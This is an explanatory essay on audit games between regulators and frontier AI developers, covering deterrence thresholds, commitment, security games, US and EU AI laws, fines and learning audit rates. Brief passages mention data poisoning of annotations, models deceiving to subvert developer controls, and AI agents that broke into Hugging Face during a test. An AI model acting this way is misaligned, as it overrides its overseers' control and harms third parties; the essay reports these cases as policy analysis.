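# Learning how to audit frontier AI developers when their compliance costs are private

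## The audit game between a regulator and an AI developer

An audit game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that can save money or effort by breaking a rule. The inspector can check for compliance only some of the time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security among the uses of such games. They also fit a government regulator and a company that develops advanced AI models. Suppose the law requires the developer to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. Thorough testing takes money and staff and may delay the launch, so the developer has a reason to skip it. The regulator has too few auditors to check every release.

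The regulator can announce in advance how often it will audit and let developers decide how to respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. One player, the leader, announces a policy, called its commitment, and must follow it. The other player, the follower, sees the commitment and chooses the action that is best for itself, called its best response. The regulator's commitment will normally involve chance. For example, it might announce that every developer faces a 40% probability of an audit in each round, where a round could be one model release or one reporting period. The developer knows this probability, but neither side knows beforehand whether an audit will happen in a given round.

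Followers usually know things about themselves that the leader does not. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace that sets fees and display rules without observing its sellers' costs, stock or demand forecasts. This private information is the follower's type. A developer's type is mainly its compliance cost, which is the amount it would save by skipping the safety obligation.

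### One developer, one obligation

Write c for the compliance cost and p for the audit rate, the probability that the regulator audits the developer in a given round. Audits do not always succeed, so let d be the detection rate, the probability that an audit finds a violation that is there. Let F be the penalty, meaning everything the developer loses when the regulator finds a violation: the fine, but also lost customers and contracts. Skipping the tests saves c for certain and costs F with probability p × d. The developer therefore complies if

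c ≤ p × d × F,

or, put in terms of the audit rate, if p is at least c/(dF). That fraction is the deterrence threshold, the lowest audit rate at which this developer complies.

Suppose the developer saves c = $4 million by skipping its tests, an audit has an even chance of catching the violation (d = 0.5), and the penalty is F = $20 million. An audit then costs a violator $10 million on average, so the threshold audit probability is 4/10, or 0.4. Catching every violation would halve the threshold to 0.2, as would doubling the penalty. If the developer instead saved $12 million, the threshold would be 1.2 at the original penalty and detection rate. Since no probability exceeds 1, no amount of auditing would then deter it.

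The developer in this model is myopic, meaning it considers only the current round. A patient developer would also weigh how its response today changes the audits it faces later. The model also assumes that the developer knows d and F, cares only about averages, and complies either fully or not at all.

Suppose an audit costs the regulator $1 million, a violation does $50 million of harm on average, and catching a violation is worth $10 million to the regulator, perhaps because it can then order the missing tests before more people use the model. An audit of a violator catches the violation half the time, so it is worth $5 million on average. The table gives the average payoff to each side, in millions of dollars.

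| | Developer complies | Developer skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator audits | regulator −1, developer 0 | regulator −46, developer −6 |
| Regulator does not audit | regulator 0, developer 0 | regulator −50, developer +4 |

### What commitment is worth

Now suppose there is no announcement and both sides choose at the same time. If the developer were sure to comply, the regulator would save its million by not auditing. But if the regulator were sure not to audit, the developer would skip the tests, and the regulator would then want to audit. No pair of certain actions is stable, so in the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), both sides act at random.

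The regulator audits at a rate of 0.4 because that rate makes the developer indifferent between complying and skipping its tests. An audit costs $1 million and brings in $5 million when it catches a violation, so the regulator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the developer skips its tests in 20% of rounds. At that violation rate, the regulator loses an average of 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million a round.

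Now suppose the regulator commits to the same audit rate of 0.4. The developer gains nothing by skipping, so it complies, and the regulator pays only for its audits, which average 0.4 × $1 million, or $0.4 million a round. The developer is no worse off, since its average payoff is zero with or without the commitment. The regulator's entire saving of $9.6 million a round comes from eliminating the violations that occur when it does not commit.

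Without commitment, doubling the penalty to $40 million does not change the violation rate, which depends only on the regulator's own payoffs. The regulator audits half as often, the developer still skips 20% of the time, and the loss stays at $10 million. If a catch were worth less than $2 million to the regulator, an audit would never be worth its cost once the developer had made its choice. The regulator would stop auditing, the developer would always skip, and the loss would rise to $50 million a round. So commitment seems to matter most for an agency that cares about preventing harm but gets no particular reward for uncovering it.

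This result goes back to work on arms control. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied a player who has promised to perform a duty and an inspector who occasionally checks. He let the inspector announce its random strategy in advance, and noticed that the other player cannot do the same because it cannot openly threaten to break its promise. The same asymmetry lets the regulator lead here, because a developer can hardly announce that it will skip some of its legally required tests. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in their survey *Inspection Games*, treat leadership by announcement as a natural fit for inspection problems in general. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved for a broad class of games that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it could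 get if both sides moved simultaneously.

The regulator will be tempted to break its commitment, because once the developer has complied, each audit costs a million dollars and only confirms what everyone expected. A regulator free to reconsider would quietly cancel some audits, and a developer who foresaw this would stop complying again. Von Stengel follows Maschler in assuming a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with a probability that outsiders can verify. A statute or a published audit budget could partly serve the same purpose, though neither lets a developer check its odds of being audited in quite the same way.

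Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, add the caveat that committing to an enforcement strategy is not always in the enforcer's interest. This does not contradict von Stengel and Zamir, because Leshem and Tabbach compare moving first with a different alternative, in which the enforcer waits, sees how much violation there is and then sets the level of enforcement to match. In the AI testing example, a regulator that could see a skipped test before deciding whether to audit would do slightly better by waiting, though it would hardly need the audit if it could see that much. It would audit only violators, so the developer would comply, knowing that a skipped test would be audited, and the regulator would spend nothing on audits.

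Commitment also works differently when the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the inspected party can count them, as in von Stengel's model. Suppose there are two periods and one visit, a visit always catches a violation in the same period, and the penalty equals the gain from one violation. The inspector should commit to visiting in the first period with probability 1/3, and in the second if it has not already visited. The inspected party then acts legally as long as the visit is outstanding, but if the visit comes in the first period, it violates in the second. With commitment, the inspector never catches a violation, because all violations happen after the visits have run out. Announcing an audit rate for every round, as in the example above, assumes that the audit budget does not visibly run out.

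### The edge of the threshold

At a rate of exactly 0.4 the developer is indifferent, and the calculation above assumes that it complies. This follows the usual convention that followers break ties in the leader's favour, which is justified because the leader can always raise the rate slightly. At 0.41 the developer strictly prefers to comply, and the extra audits cost $10,000 a round. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead assumes that those under audit settle on whatever equilibrium is worst for the auditor, and proves that in some games no audit policy is then exactly optimal. The example shows how this can happen, although the distinction hardly matters in practice. Under that assumption 0.4 fails, every higher rate works, and there is no smallest number above 0.4.

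It matters that the regulator loses far more when its audit rate is just below the threshold than when it is just above. At 0.39, one percentage point too low, the developer skips every time and the regulator loses about $48.4 million a round. One point too high costs the regulator $10,000 a round, and the loss grows slowly as the rate rises further.

### Security games and audit games

Real inspectors have several things to watch at once, and security games are Stackelberg games that model this situation. A defender with a limited number of guards, patrols or inspectors commits to a probability of covering each target. An attacker observes those probabilities and picks one target to attack. In the standard version, each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chose and whether the defender had covered it.

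For example, suppose a defender has one patrol to guard two targets. An attacker gains 6 from the first target if it is unguarded, 3 from the second if it is unguarded, and nothing from a guarded target. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol splits its time evenly, the attacker can gain an average of 3 by attacking the first target. If the patrol guards the first target two thirds of the time and the second one third, the attacker gains an average of 2 from either target. This is the defender's best split, because any other would let the attacker average more than 2 at one of the targets. To calculate it, the defender needs to know the attacker's valuations of 6 and 3.

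Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this method since 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes ARMOR, a program that schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, since November 2007, dog patrols in the terminals. The police could not watch every road and terminal, and an attacker could study a fixed timetable and plan around it. ARMOR therefore randomises the schedule, giving more weight to the places where an attack would do most damage. It also allows for several types of adversary, from terrorists to drug smugglers and petty criminals, each with its own payoffs and estimated frequency. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the leader does not know which type of follower it faces.

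After a six-month trial, the police gave very positive feedback on ARMOR's usefulness, but nobody could count any attacks it prevented. Pita and colleagues guarantee only that ARMOR makes the best use of a given number of officers and dogs "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

The United States Coast Guard adopted a related system, PROTECT, for its patrols in the Port of Boston. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports that the Coast Guard judged the deployment a success and went on to evaluate the system in New York. PROTECT relaxes the assumption of a perfect best response by using a quantal response model, in which the attacker tends towards better options but doesn't always choose the best one. The model still needs an estimate of what the attacker wants.

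Security games assume that an attack is coming. An auditor is more interested in whether a violation will happen at all, and also has a say in the punishment. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, built both features into the model. Their main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without good reason. The hospital chooses the probability of auditing each kind of access and a level of punishment x. If an employee commits a violation that the hospital audits with probability p, the employee's average payoff is

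p × (Uᵃ − x) + (1 − p) × Uᵘ,

where Uᵃ and Uᵘ are the benefits of the violation with and without an audit, before any punishment. To let the employee behave, Blocki and colleagues add a dummy target with all its payoffs set to zero. The developer in the example above is a special case with one real target and one dummy. Both benefits equal c, the punishment is F, and once the detection rate is put in, the expression comes to c − pdF, which is negative exactly when the developer prefers to comply.

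In Blocki and colleagues' model, a hospital loses productivity when its staff work in fear of fines. This loss grows with the punishment x whether or not anyone breaks a rule, which gives the hospital a reason not to set x as high as possible and hardly audit at all. The economist Gary Becker had analysed this trade-off between detection and punishment in 1968. Choosing x also makes the problem harder to compute, because the audit probabilities and the punishment are multiplied together, and the standard methods for security games no longer apply directly. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as the user likes in a reasonable time.

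They also argue that the regulator should publish its audit strategy. Computer security has a long-standing rule against relying on secrecy. A good cipher stays safe even when the enemy knows how it works, and they think an audit scheme should too. An AI regulator has a further reason to publish, since a developer can only respond to an audit rate it knows about.

Later work has made the model more flexible. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several auditors, each able to examine only some of the possible violations, and for a separate punishment for each violation. Das and colleagues study large populations of claimants, such as those for Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can verify only a fraction of claims. As in the earlier model, the response has a threshold: claimants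 lie if they would gain more by lying than by telling the truth, and otherwise report honestly. The agency moves this threshold by changing its audit probabilities.

### Security games for AI oversight

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose applying security games to AI safety. They argue that most safety methods focus on the model and treat the people around it as passive and harmless, even though annotators, evaluators and developers have their own interests. Their short position paper describes three uses for these games but includes no experiments.

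The first use is in training data. Companies tune their models on human judgements of which answers are better, often from large crowds of paid annotators, and a malicious annotator can corrupt some of these judgements. Kim and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 1–5% of such data meaningfully shifted a model's outputs. They propose that the company commit to a randomised policy of rechecking annotators and samples. Attackers would in practice learn only part of that policy, but a policy designed to withstand full observation should also withstand partial leaks. The second use is in evaluation, to divide scarce reviewers between fields such as coding, where errors may be frequent and mostly minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer and much more harmful. The third is in deployment, where an organisation decides which of several models should handle which tasks, given that attackers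 or bad luck will expose any weak spots.

In none of these proposals is the developer the party that might break the rules, so the game between a regulator and a developer is related to them but isn't an instance of them. Both face the same obstacle, which is that solving a security game requires knowing the payoffs. For data auditing, Kim and colleagues write, this means estimating how much harm each corrupted sample causes, despite noise, collusion between annotators and changing datasets. For evaluation, it means learning what attackers are like from a limited record of past attacks. For deployment, the risks of each model on each task are often unknown, and the defender would have to learn them while making decisions. Kim and colleagues list this learning problem as a key challenge and leave it open.

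### The number the regulator does not have

The threshold in the example is c/(dF). The regulator can probably estimate d by testing its own audits, and it has some influence over F, but c, the developer's compliance cost, is private. That cost depends on how long the tests take, what the staff would otherwise be doing and how much a few weeks' delay matters against a competitor. A regulator that believes c is $4 million and audits at a rate of 0.4 will not deter a developer whose true cost is $5 million, because the threshold is then 0.5.

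In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) call it unreasonable in practice to assume that the leader knows every possible follower's payoffs. Their example is a security game, in which the defender would have to know every conceivable attacker's target preferences. A regulator can instead learn by repeatedly announcing an audit rate, observing the result, and adjusting the rate.

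Regret, the standard measure of the cost of learning, is the leader's total loss from not having used the best fixed policy from the start. If that policy would earn OPT per round on average, the regret after T rounds is T × OPT minus what the leader can expect to earn with its learning method. In the example, the best fixed policy is an audit rate of 0.4. A cautious regulator that audits at 0.6 wastes $0.2 million a round, so its regret after ten rounds is $2 million. A regulator that tries 0.3 for a single round loses $48.8 million instead of $0.4 million, which adds $48.4 million of regret, as much as 242 rounds of auditing at 0.6. Researchers call a learning method "no-regret" if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

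How well any method can do depends on what the regulator sees after each round. Under action feedback, it sees only whether the developer did the tests or skipped them. Under type feedback, it also learns which type of developer it faced. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, draw this distinction for a leader that knows all the possible types and their payoffs but not how often each type occurs. In Bollini and colleagues' setting, the leader doesn't know the possible types or their payoffs either. Type feedback tells it only whether this round's follower is the same type as one it met earlier, and it still has to work out from responses what followers of that type will do.

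An AI regulator starts, at best, with action feedback. Suppose it learns of every skipped test, whether through its own audits, leaks, journalists or accidents. It would then know whether the developer complied at an audit rate of 0.4, but not how close the decision was. Can it find a good audit rate from such responses alone, and how many $50 million violations would occur before it did?

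## What current laws let regulators audit, penalise and observe

In the audit game, the regulator announces how often it will audit at random and keeps to that rate. None of the American or European laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) sets such a rate. Most require developers to publish documents and report accidents, and leave the state to act when something looks wrong. The laws do specify whom a regulator can examine, how much it can fine them and what it can see.

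### Reports without inspections in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the state's main law on the subject. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

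The developer therefore writes the rule it has to follow. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but prescribes no particular test. A developer that finds a test expensive can leave it out, or remove it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In the previous section's model, the developer could only comply or skip. Under SB 53 it can also promise less, so it partly chooses its own compliance cost, and a record of perfect compliance may only mean that its framework required little.

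The state does receive a fair amount of information from large developers. With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

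All of this comes from the developer. In the simplest version of the learning problem, the regulator sees whether the developer did the tests, but under SB 53 it sees the developer's statement that it did them. A materially false statement is a violation unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but someone still has to discover that it is false.

SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or order an audit. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue and can investigate under general powers that predate the Act. Employees who manage safety risks can also take their concerns to the Attorney General, and the Act forbids developers from retaliating against them. A violator therefore runs some risk of exposure even when the audit rate is zero, but the state doesn't control that risk and can't announce it.

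*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. The statute clearly lets companies design their own practices, but its provisions for verification are weaker. The report itself concludes that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluations and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

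### Auditors and audit schedules

*California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

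Neither law requires developers to be audited. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary in a California Senate press release. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 that the registry would prepare the state in case a later law required audits. In the model, these laws might eventually raise the detection rate d by keeping out incompetent auditors, but they do not change the audit rate p.

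How high d could go depends largely on what auditors are allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An audit at the lowest level could miss much of what one at the highest would catch, so two regulators with the same audit rate might deter very different developers.

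Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The act also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publication of the results. If a round of the game lasts a year, the audit rate is 1. An agency can't go back on this commitment because the legislature made it in statute.

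This annual audit requirement is the closest American law comes to the model's announced policy, but the audits aren't random, so a state couldn't vary the audit rate to learn a developer's deterrence threshold. The choice of which releases to examine closely could still be random. A developer may release several models between annual audits, and an auditor who can't examine all of them closely could draw some at random. Each release might then have a 0.4 chance of close examination, or whatever chance the auditor announced.

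The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, whose reputations depend on what they sign. It points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company ruined by fraud. Missing a violation can therefore destroy an auditor, but even a large and experienced auditor can miss one for years, so an audit rate of 1 doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

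New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is closer to California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the Act in December 2025, it said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The Act creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports, but it sets no audit schedule. The Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements.

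The European Union has the strongest powers of inspection. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2026. Article 92 allows the office to demand access to a model, including its source code, and to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

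The office may use this power when the documents it has requested don't settle whether a provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The drafters evidently expected the office to react to warning signs, but the systemic-risk ground looks wide enough for it to announce that it will evaluate, for example, a random 40% of new high-risk models. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this. The office could also drop the policy at any time, so a developer would have to take the announcement on trust.

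### The December 2026 bill

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed permanent rather than occasional oversight of large frontier AI developers. Under her bill, AB 1, the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to oversee them, according to her official summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A developer would now count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

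The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1 in *RTFB*, describing it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement, and notes that it would lower the size threshold to 10²⁵ operations. In every round, however short, permanent evaluators would push the audit rate close to 1. The state rather than the developer would choose them, and they would see the tests as they happened instead of reading about them afterwards.

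Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet introduced, that would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

| Law | Who examines the developer, and how often | What the regulator sees | Can it commit to a random audit rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody routinely | Published frameworks and reports, confidential summaries, incident reports, whistleblowers | No, it has no audit power |
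| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Approved or registered auditors, if a developer hires them | Who is qualified to audit | No, audits are voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit schedule | Safety protocols and incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors, every year | Frameworks, reports and audit results | The rate is fixed at one audit a year |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or its experts, when grounds arise | Documents, serious incidents and, in an evaluation, the model itself | Perhaps, but nothing would bind it |
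| California AB 1 (proposed) | State-assigned evaluators, on a continuing basis | Work inside the developer and faster incident reports | Little need, since scrutiny is continuous |

### Enforcement after an incident

Without routine audits, regulators usually discover violations when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, November 2026).

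It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the state. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is someone accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, if this results in death or injury. The second is harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises, and the third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody would probably have to qualify as the fourth kind, and whether it does could be disputed. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold, and that the public knows about recent losses of control largely because companies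 chose to report them. AB 1 would widen the definition to include these incidents.

A lawsuit after an incident can also deter developers, but it may need a larger penalty than an audit does. Suppose that skipping the tests leads to a visible incident 5% of the time, that developers who do the tests never have one, and that every incident ends in a penalty. A developer that saves $4 million by skipping will comply only if the penalty is at least $80 million. Under the previous section's audit policy, with an audit rate of 0.4 and a detection rate of 0.5, a violator is penalised 20% of the time, so a penalty of $20 million is enough. If skipping leads to an incident less than 5% of the time, or some lawsuits fail, the penalty after an incident must be more than $80 million.

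The state also learns less from a lawsuit than from an audit. Other developers may infer from the suit against OpenAI that California is willing to go to court, and so expect a higher penalty. But the state can't learn from the suit how many of them skipped similar precautions and were lucky. Although the state can decide how aggressively to sue, it can't control how often a skipped test leads to an incident that people notice.

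### When the fine is too small to deter

SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

Take the developer from the previous section, which saves c = $4 million by skipping its tests and faces a detection rate of d = 0.5. If the fine were the whole penalty, F would be $1 million and the deterrence threshold would be

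c/(dF) = 4/(0.5 × 1) = 8.

The regulator would have to audit with a probability of 800%. Even if the regulator audited every round, a violator would lose only $0.5 million on average and come out $3.5 million ahead. With perfect audits (d = 1), the required probability would still be 400%.

The cap also limits what the regulator can learn. If a developer skips its tests even when an audit is certain, the regulator can infer only that c is more than $500,000. A developer that saves $600,000 by skipping would respond the same way as one that saves $400 million. Lower audit rates reveal even less about such developers, since they skip at those rates too.

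The next table repeats the calculation for other laws, again with d = 0.5 and no losses beyond the fine. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's office. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds €500 million. California's legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025).

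| Maximum fine | Largest saving it can deter | Audit rate needed to deter a saving of 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | $0.5 million | Impossible |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | $1.5 million | Impossible |
| $10 million (California, before the cut) | $5 million | 0.8 |
| €15 million (EU, turnover up to €500 million) | €7.5 million | 0.53 |
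| €300 million (EU, turnover of €10 billion) | €150 million | 0.03 |

These are maximum fines, so deterring a developer that expects a court or the Commission to impose less will take more auditing. But one decision to skip tests can break several rules. A developer might fail to follow its own framework, say in its public report that it did, and repeat the claim to the Office of Emergency Services. Three violations at the full $1 million each would still deter a developer only if skipping the tests saved it no more than $1.5 million. If an audit were certain, it would take eight such violations to deter the developer in the example.

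The fine is only one part of F. In the previous section F was $20 million, so if the fine is $1 million, the other $19 million has to come from other losses. Customers may cancel contracts, particularly banks, hospitals and government departments, which have to answer for their own suppliers. Insurers may charge more. People harmed by the model can sue and use the finding as evidence. The developer may also have to withdraw the model while it carries out the missing tests, which could easily be the largest loss. A company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in about $27 million a day, so one day off the market would cost it far more in sales than California's maximum fine.

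AB 1 would make that kind of loss more likely. Newsweek reports that the bill would let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Such an order is meant to contain a danger, so a developer that skipped a test on a harmless model might never face one. But when deciding whether to skip the test, the developer doesn't know for certain that the model is harmless.

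Concern for reputation may encourage developers to invest in safety less than one would hope. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots on it. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy assumes that the supplier's own reputation does not, and that the supplier gains from safety only because businesses will pay more for a safer model. He finds that it may then invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because the fees don't fully reward it for the benefits. His analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic ones, and a scandal about skipped safety tests would probably damage the developer's own reputation. Still, some of the loss from a violation can fall on the developer's customers, and F should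 exclude that part.

Since the regulator can't see most of these losses, F is partly private too. If a developer complies at an audit rate of 0.4 when d is 0.5, the regulator learns that c is at most a fifth of F, but not the size of either. This doesn't matter much for setting an audit rate, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of c to F, but it matters a great deal if the legislature changes the fine. Raising California's cap from $1 million to $10 million would halve the threshold of a developer that stands to lose $8 million in other ways, since its F would go from $9 million to $18 million. The threshold of a developer that stands to lose $500 million in other ways would fall by less than 2%.

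### What compliance costs

Most public figures on compliance costs come from other industries, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* collects several of them. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and another estimate puts the cost of complying with financial crime rules in the United States and Canada at $61 billion. The average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. At that rate, a developer with a wage bill of $1 billion would spend $13.4 million a year on regulation of every kind.

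Such totals are a poor guide to what one developer saves by skipping one obligation. Much of the spending is on paperwork, which a developer that secretly skips its tests still has to do because a missing report would reveal the violation. The developer also wouldn't save the full cost of testing, because it would run some of the tests without any legal duty, since customers dislike unreliable models and engineers need to know what they have built. Only the cost of tests it would run solely because the law requires them counts towards c, and an outsider can't easily tell which tests those are.

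Delay may cost more than the testing itself. If testing holds up a new model by two weeks, a developer with $10 billion in annual sales that expects the model to raise them by 1% forgoes about $3.8 million in sales, close to the $4 million in the example. If the model would raise sales by 10%, the figure is $38 million. The regulator can observe the length of the delay, but the rest of the calculation depends on the developer's internal sales forecast and on when it expects competitors to release their own models. *Automated Compliance* similarly argues that opportunity costs in general are harder to observe than direct compliance costs, and may be much larger over time because growth compounds.

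Staff time is hard to price for the same reason. A researcher who spends a month testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs the company a month's salary plus the value of the work they would otherwise have done. Even the developer can only roughly estimate that value, and it has good commercial reasons to keep its estimate secret, because a competitor could use it to learn how the company divides its people and computers between projects. None of the documents that SB 53 requires has to state what an assessment cost.

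These costs will change as AI takes over more of the work. *Automated Compliance* predicts that AI systems will run safety evaluations, search other models for weaknesses and file transparency reports more cheaply than people can. Some costs would remain, such as tests that need human judgement and waiting periods fixed by law. The threshold could therefore fall quickly for a developer whose main expense is staff but change little for one whose main expense is delay. The paper also proposes "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once automation had brought the cost of compliance below a set level. Someone would first have to measure that cost, and the companies with the best information would have an incentive to overstate it.

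Another bill introduced in California on December 7 would reveal a small part of these costs. According to Newsweek, SB 27 would require developers to report each month how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and the figures would be independently verified. A regulator could combine the share used for reducing risks with the market price of computing to estimate what a developer spends on running safety tests, but it would still have to guess how much a two-week delay costs the developer.

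## Learning one developer's threshold from its responses

A regulator that can't work out a developer's compliance cost from documents can still learn about it by announcing different audit rates and watching how the developer responds. This is easiest with a single myopic developer whose costs never change, when the regulator learns of every test the developer skips. Real cases will rarely be this simple, so this one suggests the best a regulator could hope for.

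### Bisection on the audit rate

When the developer has one obligation, the regulator is looking for a single number, the deterrence threshold, and bisection takes the fewest rounds. The regulator announces the audit rate in the middle of the range where the threshold could be, then uses the developer's response to decide which half to keep.

In this example, the regulator faces the developer with a threshold of 0.4 and knows only that the developer would comply if an audit were certain. The table shows the search, with the regulator's average loss in millions of dollars.

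| Round | Announced rate | Response | Threshold is between | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Complies | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Skips | 0.25 and 0.5 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Skips | 0.375 and 0.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | Complies | 0.375 and 0.4375 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4063 | Complies | 0.375 and 0.4063 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.3906 | Skips | 0.3906 and 0.4063 | 48.4 |
| 7 | 0.3984 | Skips | 0.3984 and 0.4063 | 48.4 |

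After seven rounds the range is 1/128 wide, so the regulator knows the threshold to within 0.01. Three more rounds would narrow that to 0.001. If it stops at seven, it should announce the top of the range, 0.4063, from then on, because it has already seen the developer comply at that rate. This costs only about $6,000 a round more than the ideal rate of 0.4.

But every probe below the threshold produces a violation, and there were four here. The seven rounds cost the regulator about $196 million, compared with $2.8 million for a regulator that knew the threshold, so the regret was about $193 million.

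The search probably wasn't worth it. After the first round the regulator knew that a rate of 0.5 works, and staying there would have wasted $0.1 million a round. The other six rounds of bisection save slightly less than that in each later round, so it takes about 2,050 further rounds to recover their cost. If a round is one model release, the developer will probably never release that many models.

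Bisection keeps the number of rounds low but doesn't necessarily limit the damage. A regulator could get the same precision by stepping down from 0.5 by 0.01 a round. This would take twelve rounds in all but lead to only one violation, at 0.39, and the regulator's regret would be about $49 million.

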